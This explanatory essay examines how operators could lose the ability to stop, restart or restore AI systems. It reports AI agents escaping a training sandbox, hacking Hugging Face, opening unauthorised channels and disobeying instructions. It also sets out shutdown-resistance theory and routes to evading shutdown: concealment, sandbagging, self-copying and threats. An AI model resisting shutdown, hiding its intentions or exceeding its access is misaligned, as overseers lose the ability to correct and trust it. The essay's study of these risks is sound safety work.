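# Losing the ability to stop, restart or restore an AI system

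## What operators need in order to control an AI system

An operator (the organisation, and the people in it, responsible for running an AI system) can lose the ability to stop the system, start it again or return it to an earlier state. For example, a model may keep working for hours after everyone with the authority to halt it has given the order, or it may stop for good because no command from anyone at the company can restart it.

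A milder version happened in September 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. An agent, meaning an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions by itself, reached the internet from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it. It ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The orders to stop and to start again both worked, though the order to stop came late. Whether such orders work depends on a lot of machinery and on several groups of people, each of which controls only part of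 it.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

A trained model is stored as a very large file of weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. To do so, an operator loads the file onto servers with specialised chips, where a program called an inference engine feeds the model requests and returns its output. Scheduling software decides which jobs run on which servers. Login and key systems check who is giving a command and whether that person may give it. If the model is to act as an agent, it also needs a harness, software that turns its output into actions such as sending an email or running code, and feeds the results back. All of this needs networks, electricity and buildings, and a careful operator also keeps backups.

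Different people command each of these. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, listed who in the United States could act against an out-of-control system at each level, and why the action might fail. Their list, rearranged by layer and with rows added for the harness, the scheduler and the backups, looks like this:

| Layer | Who usually gives the orders | Why an order to stop may fail |
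|---|---|---|
| Harness | The firm or person who deployed the agent | It can run on other machines and switch to another company's model |
| Weights and inference engine | The developer, or a customer with a licensed copy | Other copies already run on servers the developer does not control |
| Scheduling software | The engineers who run the servers | It reaches only the jobs that it manages |
| Login and key systems | Security staff at the operator and its cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about |
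| Servers and buildings | The data centre's operator | That company is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Networks | Internet carriers, exchanges, the data centre's operator | One missed path keeps the connection open |
| Electricity | The utility, the grid operator, the government | Backup power keeps the site running |
| Backups | Storage engineers or a storage provider | A stored copy survives the stop, and someone can run it later |

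Authority can be widely divided across these rows. In a scenario that Colgan and colleagues work through, a developer licenses a model's weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre that houses many companies' servers. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. If the agent then gives the firm false logs, the firm can order a shutdown but sees no reason to do so. The developer knows the underlying model best but has no means of shutting the agent down.

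Within a single company, the chain of control is shorter, but someone still has to set it up. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research jobs, and Raj (2026) describes how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job first requests an identifying number from the central service. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, which checks with the service whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the service a termination request, and from then on the engines reject the job's requests. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the delay between the decision to stop and the end of output as 35 seconds or less. The delay comes from a cache, a short-term store of earlier permissions that helps the service handle the volume of requests.

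OpenAI built the switch into its inference programs because all research output passes through a small number of them, and they are fairly uniform. Researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so OpenAI did not want to rely on that code to stop itself. A job's own process may therefore keep running after the stop order, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, but it gets nothing more from the model. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and CIOL found no independent test results behind it. The system covers only research; the models that serve customers run on separate infrastructure with its own way to take a model down.

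Authority over a running job differs from authority over a product. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it expects its monitoring teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. A four-person OpenAI safety committee, led by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a new system, according to the Associated Press article *Who is Zico Kolter?*. The power to halt a release is of limited use against a model that has reached the internet while still in training.

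Commands at lower layers are less selective. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today in September 2026 that stopping an AI system in one building could be "trivially easy", a matter of cutting the power or blocking internet access. This would also halt everything else in the building, including other customers' work. Cutting the grid connection may not be enough, however. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost theirs. Large AI services also run in many data centres at once, so there is no single place to cut the power, as The Indian Express (2026) notes.

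Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, goes further in the USA Today article. He argues that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping an agent, because a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, can run anywhere, and can switch from one company's model to another's. This seems too pessimistic about what an operator can do. A harness does nothing without a model, and each company can cut off the accounts that use its model. Nguyen's argument holds for stopping an agent everywhere, but much less for a company's control over the servers it runs.

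The login and key systems probably deserve more attention than the power supply, because commands to most of the other layers travel through them. When an engineer types a halt command, the servers act on it only if they accept her key. If the operator's staff lose their keys, a situation usually called lockout, nobody at the company can use the weights, the servers or the power supply, even if all of them still work.

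### Stop, restart and restore

Controlling an AI system means being able to stop, restart and restore it. Restarting brings a stopped or dormant system back under the operator's authority. Restoring returns it to an earlier state that the operator trusts.

Stopping, restarting and restoring an AI system have different requirements. To stop a system, the operator needs one layer that every running copy depends on and that still responds to commands. Restarting requires more, because nearly all the layers have to work together again, sometimes in a particular order, and the operator's keys have to give access to them. Because the definition includes authority, a system that comes back up under somebody else's control does not count as restarted by the operator. Restoring requires a stored copy and a way to know that it dates from before the trouble.

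Strengthening operators' power to stop a system can weaken their power to keep it running. Control Room "fails closed", meaning that the inference engines refuse every request while the central service is down. An attacker therefore cannot keep a model running by disabling that service. But a long outage would leave OpenAI's research models idle even if nothing was wrong with them, unless the engineers had prepared another means of access.

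Operators can lose the ability to restart an AI system while keeping the ability to stop and restore it. Suppose a freight company runs an agent on a cluster of rented servers, where it reads customers' emails, books lorries and pays hauliers. Staff notice some odd bookings and successfully halt the cluster. They then discover that the cluster's scheduling software only accepts jobs signed with a certain key, and that the only copy of the key was on a disk that has since failed. They can restore last week's version of the agent to the servers, but they can't start it.

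Now suppose the halt fails because someone, or the agent itself, has changed the administrators' passwords. The cluster rejects the staff's commands, and the agent keeps booking lorries. The company still has a clean backup and a second cluster, so it can have a trusted copy running there by lunchtime, but it would then have two agents booking lorries and control only the copy.

A failure to restore can be harder to notice. The staff can stop and start the agent whenever they like, but it developed a fault months ago, and every nightly backup since has copied that fault. No sound version remains, so each restart brings back the same faulty agent.

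None of these losses is necessarily irreversible. A loss should be called irreversible only if no available action can undo it. Rebuilding a scheduler or phoning the data centre's owner might reverse the loss within a week, at some expense. A week may still be long enough to ruin a small freight company, but that doesn't make the loss irreversible.

### A system's state and its effects in the world

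Suppose, finally, that the freight company successfully halts the agent on Monday, restores Friday's version and restarts it. The weights, settings and stored records are exactly as they were on Friday. But over the weekend the agent sent 900 emails and paid 40 hauliers, and restoring the agent does not undo this. Customers have read the emails, and some have acted on them. The bank may recover part of the money if the hauliers cooperate.

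An operator can reverse changes to an AI system's state on machines it controls, or should control, but reversing the system's effects mostly means changing things that belong to other people, which the operator has to ask them to do. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of suspicious activity on its own systems to 19 July. The break-in had ended six days before that discovery, so OpenAI could not have undone it by switching off its own systems.

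The state may also have been in doubt. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at the newspaper's summit in November that the agents had also taken over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. CIOL's summary of OpenAI's investigation is more restrained, saying that the agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and set up unauthorised communication channels. Russell made his remark in a talk, and it doesn't make clear how much of the infrastructure OpenAI's staff could no longer control, or for how long.

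In July 2026, OpenAI described a case in which its staff had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI could have halted the model, rolled it back or deleted it within the same minute, but the post would still have gone out.

How much there is to undo depends largely on what the operator allowed beforehand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, singles out how critical the systems an AI system touches are, its access to the internet or cloud computing, and its permission to do things such as make payments. A customer service chatbot with no such access leaves little behind, but an agent that can rent servers might leave a copy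 of itself on someone else's machine. The system's state and its effects can then no longer be neatly separated, because restoring the original does nothing about the copy.

### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording separates cases where recovery is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and the two call for different preparations. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that people need a response plan for the first kind, and that only work done beforehand is useful for the second.

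Other definitions of loss of control are wider. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's two and a half hours in September arguably meet that definition, but they fall far short of the narrower one.

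The narrow definition leaves out some cases that an operator would care about a great deal. If an employee shuts out his colleagues and runs the system himself, the case falls outside the definition because somebody still controls the system, even though the operator has lost control of it. A system that has stopped for good also falls outside, because it is no longer operating. Bengio and colleagues also limit their chapter to what they call active loss of control. They treat separately the passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

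There are roughly four views on whether and how operators might lose these powers. Some researchers expect that a capable enough AI system, pursuing goals its makers never intended, would take control by evading or disabling whatever could stop it. Others worry more about insiders, who could use their legitimate access to an operator's systems to lock everyone else out. A third view is that operators could lose the power to intervene without anyone taking it, if engineers build systems that nobody can cleanly halt or start and the rest of society comes to depend on them. Sceptics think operators will keep control, either because AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

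## The argument that an AI system would take control from its operators

People who expect an AI system to take control from its operators argue from the system's goals. A system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it after a shutdown, so a system capable enough to recognize this has a reason to prevent the shutdown. They do not usually picture the system as malicious or afraid of death. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) retells Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is ordered to fetch a cup of coffee and disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

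Several more things have to be true before this becomes a loss of control. The system must choose its actions by predicting which of them will further its goal. That goal must conflict with what the operators want when they decide to stop it, because a system that always did what they wanted would stop. The system must also know that they can stop it, and have some way to interfere. The Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and has no way to prevent it. Its goals therefore don't affect whether its operators can stop it.

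Finally, the argument requires that blocking a single shutdown order would not be enough. The people who gave the order will probably try again, so the system does better by its own goal if they can never stop it. This is why the argument concludes that the system would take control rather than only delay a shutdown. Words like "know" and "prefer" describe how such a system acts, and the argument does not depend on the system being conscious.

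### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

Parts of this argument are more than 60 years old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the popular assumption that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. He pointed to checkers programs, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

Wiener worried mainly about speed. If a machine works faster than its operators can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in this example resists the owner. Wiener came closer to the idea of resistance when he compared machines to slaves, arguing that owners want both intelligence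 and subservience but cannot completely have both. He did not explain why a machine would refuse to stop.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless something explicitly counteracts them. His main example, in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that values winning games of chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it gives a very low ranking to any action that would allow that. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because both would let it play more chess.

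Omohundro also tried to show why an advanced system would have a definite goal. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit it. He argued that a system able to modify itself would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It would then protect that function, because a later version with different goals would serve its present goals badly. The argument applies to restoring a system as well as stopping it, because the current version would have the same reason to interfere if an operator wanted to bring back an earlier version with different goals.

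The best-known recent version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they rely less on the theory of rational choice and more on strategy. They expect a smarter-than-human AI to hide its intentions until its operators can no longer respond. They also doubt that companies would act on a warning, because switching off a model would cut off revenue. They write that companies have seen models planning to steal their own weights and dismissed each case on the grounds that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. OpenAI's pause in training in September 2026 suggests that they were too pessimistic about companies, though a short pause costs much less than withdrawing a product.

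### The off-switch game

On one view, the coffee robot's mistake is being too sure that coffee is what matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) develops this view mathematically. In its model, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is.

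Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human to decide, and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by waiting and leaving the off switch working, because her decision gives it information it didn't have.

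Real people make mistakes. If the human errs at rate *e* whether the action is good or bad, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. If she errs more than about 43% of the time, this falls below 0 and the robot does better to switch itself off.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident. The table keeps the same two payoffs and varies only the probability that the action is good.

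| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting for permission. Waiting also gives it 10 if the human never errs, because that human would allow the action, but only 10(1 − *e*) if the human sometimes errs. In the last three rows, a robot facing too high an error rate acts without permission rather than switching itself off. Omohundro's chess robot belongs in the bottom row because nothing a human does with the switch could change its estimate of what a win is worth.

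Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human is fallible, its incentive to wait depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's unreliability. A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), found that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

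Uncertainty is useful only up to a point, because a robot that was as unsure as possible would be no use to anyone. Nor should a robot always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let him switch it off. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

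A deeper problem is that the robot in the game is already trying to do what is best for the human. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) had argued in *Corrigibility* that uncertainty does not help if the programmers misdescribe what the robot should be uncertain about. They imagine a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction and to learn by observation what produces it. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It would treat the programmers' objection as evidence about what satisfies people, not as a reason to change its goal.

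### Building an agent that accepts shutdown

Soares and colleagues asked whether a designer could write a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, without making it try to prevent or cause a press. The agent should also make sure that any other agents it builds obey the button, and otherwise do its ordinary task. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with this sort of correction.

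The obvious way to make an agent accept shutdown is to reward it for its task until someone presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down after that. But the two rewards have to balance. If carrying on is worth 100 points and shutting down is worth 20, the agent will give up some reward to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 200, it will give up some reward to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that its programmers have to press it.

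A cleverer method, which Soares and colleagues call utility indifference, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Let N be the score it expects from its ordinary task if nobody presses the button, and S the score it expects for shutting down if someone does. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction of N − S, so its expected score is S + (N − S) = N. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down on command and will not sacrifice any of N to change the chance of a press.

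They also prove that the agent won't accept any reduction in N to keep its shutdown working. Suppose the agent writes software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when the shutdown button is pressed takes a little extra effort, which lowers N slightly. Omitting this feature lowers S, but the correction exactly offsets that loss. So the agent omits it, however dangerous the machines are, and pressing the button stops the agent but leaves the machines running.

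The method also rewards the agent for causing its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so N rises to 10, and the correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10.

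These proofs use a small model in which the agent acts once, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. They assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and programmers who can already define shutting down, which Soares and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Programmers would have to decide, for example, whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should drop everything at once. Soares and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that no simple combination of the two rewards will work. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that designers can overcome the obvious worry that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the button.

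Thornley drops the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility and asks which weaker conditions could still lead it to interfere with its shutdown. He proves three theorems about an agent's preferences between prospects, meaning possible futures with probabilities attached.

| What follows | What the agent has to be like |
|---|---|
| If it prefers the button unpressed, it tries to prevent a press; if it prefers the button pressed, it tries to cause one | It thinks at least one step ahead, favours better chances of what it prefers, and has no objection to tampering in itself. Its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and don't depend on what else is available. Moving probability between prospects it ranks equally makes no difference to it |
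| It can lack a preference between very few pairs of long and short runs, if it has many preferences among runs of equal length | Its preferences are transitive, complete (it can rank any two prospects, if only as equal) and independent of what else is available |
| It will accept a loss now to influence the button later | Its preferences are transitive, complete and independent of what else is available. Only its success at each step and the time of shutdown matter to it, and it will sometimes give up a little now for more later |

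An agent that discovers facts illustrates the second result. Suppose it can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one, and it always prefers more facts when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, so in at least 30 it prefers one run to the other and usually has a reason to interfere with the button.

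For the third result, suppose the same agent would give up one fact today to find three more tomorrow, so it prefers finding 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to finding 5 each day. If it also prefers finding 5 each day to finding 5 today and being shut down tomorrow, then it must prefer 4 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 today and a shutdown tomorrow. It will therefore give up a fact today to avoid the shutdown. Thornley shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown. This is a problem because patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

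This proves that an agent that accepts shutdown must break at least one of the conditions, not that such an agent is impossible to build. Thornley thinks completeness may be the one to break, and is exploring ways to train agents that have no ranking between some prospects. This differs from indifference because an indifferent agent will choose the longer run as soon as it offers one extra fact, while an agent with no ranking may still have no preference.

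### How a shutdown order could fail

An agent with a reason to avoid shutdown still needs a way to avoid it. People who hold this view usually describe three ways, each of which makes a shutdown order fail at a different stage.

An AI system can use concealment to keep its operators from deciding to stop it. Operators stop a system because they have seen something wrong, so they have no reason to stop one that behaves well while they still can. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a system might also deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, so that nobody realises how closely they need to watch it. The concealment may not have to be very good, since OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in only after it had ended.

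A shutdown order can achieve little if the agent has copies in several places. Once a copy runs on someone else's servers, the operator can halt every machine it owns and that copy will keep running. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an escaped AI might run smaller versions of itself on stolen computers, or run in a rogue state's data centre, where the people able to cut the power would not want to.

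A system could also keep its operators from stopping it even when they know what it is doing. It might block their access to the controls or the power supply, or dissuade them with promises, threats or arguments for waiting another day. It may only need to delay them long enough to copy itself.

These methods support one another, so the combination is more worrying than any one alone. But the argument also requires more of the system, which must be able to hide for months, run somewhere else and hold off a determined operator. These are different abilities, and a system that acquires them one at a time may be detected before it has all three.

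### Whether trained models fit the argument

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) answers an old objection that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. It argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. This seems right as far as it goes. The robot needs no survival instinct, only a goal and a good enough model of what happens next.

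A better objection is that the models companies actually train may not have goals of this kind. Developers adjust billions of weights until the output is good enough, rather than writing a utility function, and the result might be a set of habits that work well in familiar situations but don't serve any single aim. A model might work hard at a task while it lasts and have no preference about what happens afterwards. It might also have learned that stopping when told is part of doing the task well. Such a model could fail to meet several of Thornley's conditions even though nobody planned it that way.

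Omohundro would reply that inconsistent agents lose out and therefore become more consistent. But he concedes that an inconsistency only puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage while somebody is exploiting it, and his stronger claim is about systems that redesign themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse replies more practically that companies are training models to complete long tasks by themselves, and that a model must be strongly directed towards a goal to do this reliably. Whatever models are like today, customers will pay for one that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and such a model can treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

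This reply makes interference during a task quite plausible. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a model would protect itself between tasks or plan for months to take control, because a company can sell an agent that completes its task but has no preference about whether it gets another.

Developers can also train models to leave the off switch alone, and Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this. Thornley leaves open that such training might work, but doubts that anyone could be confident that it had. "Tampering with the button" covers many behaviours, including some that no one has thought of, and developers can't yet inspect a model closely enough to know whether its aversion to tampering is general, or strong enough to outweigh its other goals. Experiments can test whether current models leave the switch alone in situations that researchers think to construct, but a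 model that hides its intentions until it can no longer be stopped would also pass those tests.

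## The argument that insiders would lock the operators out

An AI system trying to take control from its operators would first have to get their keys or find a way around them, whereas an insider with legitimate access already has the keys. People who worry about insiders can therefore assume much less about AI systems' abilities or goals. They need only assume that someone with access will one day have a reason to misuse it.

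Login and key systems can check who is giving a command, but not why. An administrator who deletes a colleague's account because the colleague has resigned gives the same command as one who deletes it to lock the colleague out. Operators need this command whenever somebody leaves or a criminal steals a password. The administrators who can use it often also manage the backups and recovery procedures. One person may therefore be able to lock everyone else out and disable whatever would let them back in, without exceeding the rights on his account.

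### Four ways to cause a lockout

| Insider | Access | Likely motive | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator who alone holds the credentials | The only working keys to some layer | Job security, pride, distrust of colleagues | Every command that needs those keys, though the system may be undamaged |
| Employee who destroys systems and backups | Ordinary rights to change and delete things | A grievance, or money | The ability to restart the system, and to restore it if no backup survives |
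| Leader who removes colleagues' access | Authority over the people who manage accounts | Power, or victory in an internal dispute | The colleagues who could have overruled the leader |
| Someone who secretly trains a model to serve one person | A part in training the model | Power, or money | Control over the model whenever that person's interests are at stake |

The operators can bargain with an administrator who alone holds the keys, because he can end the lockout by handing them over, but an employee who has destroyed the only backup can't bring it back even if he regrets it.

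A lockout caused by a leader is harder to identify. A chief executive who takes the shutdown keys away from her head of security may be acting within her powers, and her company still controls the system. It becomes a lockout once people entitled to overrule her, such as the board, find that nobody can carry out their orders. If a model is secretly loyal to one person, the staff may not notice that they have lost control. They keep their access, and the model stops and starts as they tell it to until an order conflicts with that person's interests.

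### Lockouts in court records

The documented cases involve ordinary computer systems, not AI. In July 2008 the city government of San Francisco lost control of its network for 12 days. Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, had set up the network and at first shared access with other engineers. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013), he had changed the passwords by spring 2007, and from then on only he could administer the network. He refused to give the new passwords to his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, in case Ybanez told management. Ybanez answered that he would tell them if they asked, because the passwords didn't belong to him.

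Prosecutors argued that Childs wanted to protect his job. When staff heard about possible layoffs in May 2008, he told a colleague that he had "the keys to the kingdom". He later called this a joke about his skills and testified that he had been protecting the network from managers who were careless about security.

On 9 July his managers told him they were moving him to other work and asked for the passwords. He gave them false ones. Police arrested him three days later, and on 21 July he gave the mayor the real ones through his lawyer.

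The network went on serving more than 65 city departments without an outage. But nobody at the city could diagnose a fault, change a setting, connect a new department or remove Childs as administrator. The city could still have stopped the network by cutting the power, but it couldn't count on restarting it, because Childs had arranged for the main devices to lose their settings in a power cut. Staff therefore postponed planned work on the building's electricity supply. An expert later estimated that rebuilding the settings would have cost $300,000.

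The city spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 on staff time, and work on the network continued until late November. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,485,791. On appeal he argued that the law was aimed at hackers, not employees with permission to use the system, but the judges upheld his conviction. They also rejected his challenge to the payment order. Courthouse News reports that he conceded he might owe $380,000 for the 12 days, but not the $1.1 million the city spent on security afterwards.

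The city also briefly locked its own staff out. CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* reports that prosecutors put some of the city's remote-access passwords into a public court filing. When the city changed them, nobody could connect remotely until they updated their settings.

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, planted code that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. He had lost some of his responsibilities and access in a reorganisation in 2018. The code ran when the company put him on leave in September 2019, and it affected thousands of users around the world. Together with his other sabotage, it cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies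 the company as Eaton Corporation, a power management firm. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him that August to four years in prison.

Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, wanted a ransom from his employer. At about 4 p.m. on 25 November 2023, the company's network administrators began receiving notices of password changes, then found that all but one of the accounts with full control of the network were gone. At 4:44 p.m. an email to staff demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000, and threatened to shut down 40 servers a day for ten days. The email also claimed that the company's backups were gone, but the criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (2024), does not confirm this.

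The complaint lists commands to delete 13 administrator accounts, change the passwords of 301 users, and change administrator passwords affecting 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. These figures describe what Rhyne prepared, and the complaint does not establish how many machines the commands reached. Clubic's *Il verrouille plus de 3 000 PC de son entreprise* reports that some of the threatened shutdowns went ahead, but the complaint describes them only as what would have happened if the commands had run. Rhyne pleaded guilty in April 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty*, 2026) and was sentenced that September to 32 months in prison (Townsend, *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*, 2026).

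The Justice Department's accounts of Lu and Rhyne don't give recovery times, so San Francisco's 12 days is the only firm figure. Prosecutions are also a skewed sample, because they leave out insiders nobody identified and companies whose precautions stopped an insider before he did harm.

### What carries over to AI

An AI operator's engineers log in through account systems much like those that Lu and Rhyne attacked, and its servers depend on networks like the one Childs ran. An insider could therefore lock the operator out of the systems around a model in almost the same ways, though some of the consequences could be worse.

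San Francisco was lucky that its network kept running, because the departments needed it. An AI agent that kept running for 12 days while nobody could correct it might do harm every day, so its operator might well prefer an outage.

Weights are also easier to take away than a network. Childs drove to Nevada with a laptop holding the backup settings, but the network itself stayed in San Francisco. An insider who leaves with a model's weights has taken the main part of the system, and changing the company's passwords would not disable that copy. If an insider destroyed every copy of the weights, the company would have to train the model again. For a leading model, that would cost far more than the $300,000 estimated for San Francisco's settings.

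The cases are more reassuring about what happens after a lockout. The police and courts were outside the systems that these men had locked, and none of the men could use a computer network to resist arrest. The same would be true of most disgruntled engineers at an AI company, but it might not be true of a leader whose AI system could help him resist the police and courts.

### When fewer people have to cooperate

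In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They focus on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

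The argument starts from the observation in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators rely on others, because military force requires personnel and governments need civil servants. Any of these people may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do their work, a plotter needs fewer of them, so fewer people are able to refuse.

Suppose a plan fails if any one participant refuses, and each refuses independently with probability 5%. If the plan needs 50 people, the chance that all of them go along with it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With 10 people it is about 60%, and with 3 about 86%. Real participants are not independent, because plotters choose people they trust and people tend to do what those around them are doing. Large groups are therefore a weaker safeguard than the 8% suggests, so replacing them with AI still removes some protection, but less than this calculation implies.

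AI systems might refuse too, but copies of one model have the same training and will tend to respond to the same order in the same way. Replacing 50 officials with 50 copies therefore leaves closer to one chance of refusal than 50. This could be a safeguard if the model reliably refused to help with a coup. However, the person who wants to give the order may also decide how to train the model.

Childs's case is a small example of how much an insider may depend on colleagues. He shut Ybanez out because Ybanez would not keep the codes from management. But Childs had not passed the background check for the law enforcement part of the network, so he could work there only with Ybanez as his escort. A leader who wanted to take over an AI company's systems would need more help than that. He would need engineers to change the accounts, security staff to ignore the alerts and researchers to keep the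 models running afterwards. If AI systems did these jobs, most of the people who might object would no longer be involved.

Insiders who locked the operators out would not remove everyone who could stop the system. A company's leader does not usually control the electricity utility, the internet carriers or the owner of a rented data centre, and people there could still cut the system off if they knew something was wrong. This objection is much weaker if the insider is a head of state, who may be able to give those companies orders.

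A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would also make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. If that is right, a coup adds to the danger of an AI takeover, but only if the AI has goals of its own that it would pursue given the chance.

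### Secret loyalties

An AI system can be openly loyal to a leader. If a company's models take orders only from its chief executive, staff can see this in the settings or find out when the models turn down their requests, and the board can object. Forethought's report treats secret loyalties as a separate risk, because other people have no occasion to refuse when only the plotter knows about the loyalty.

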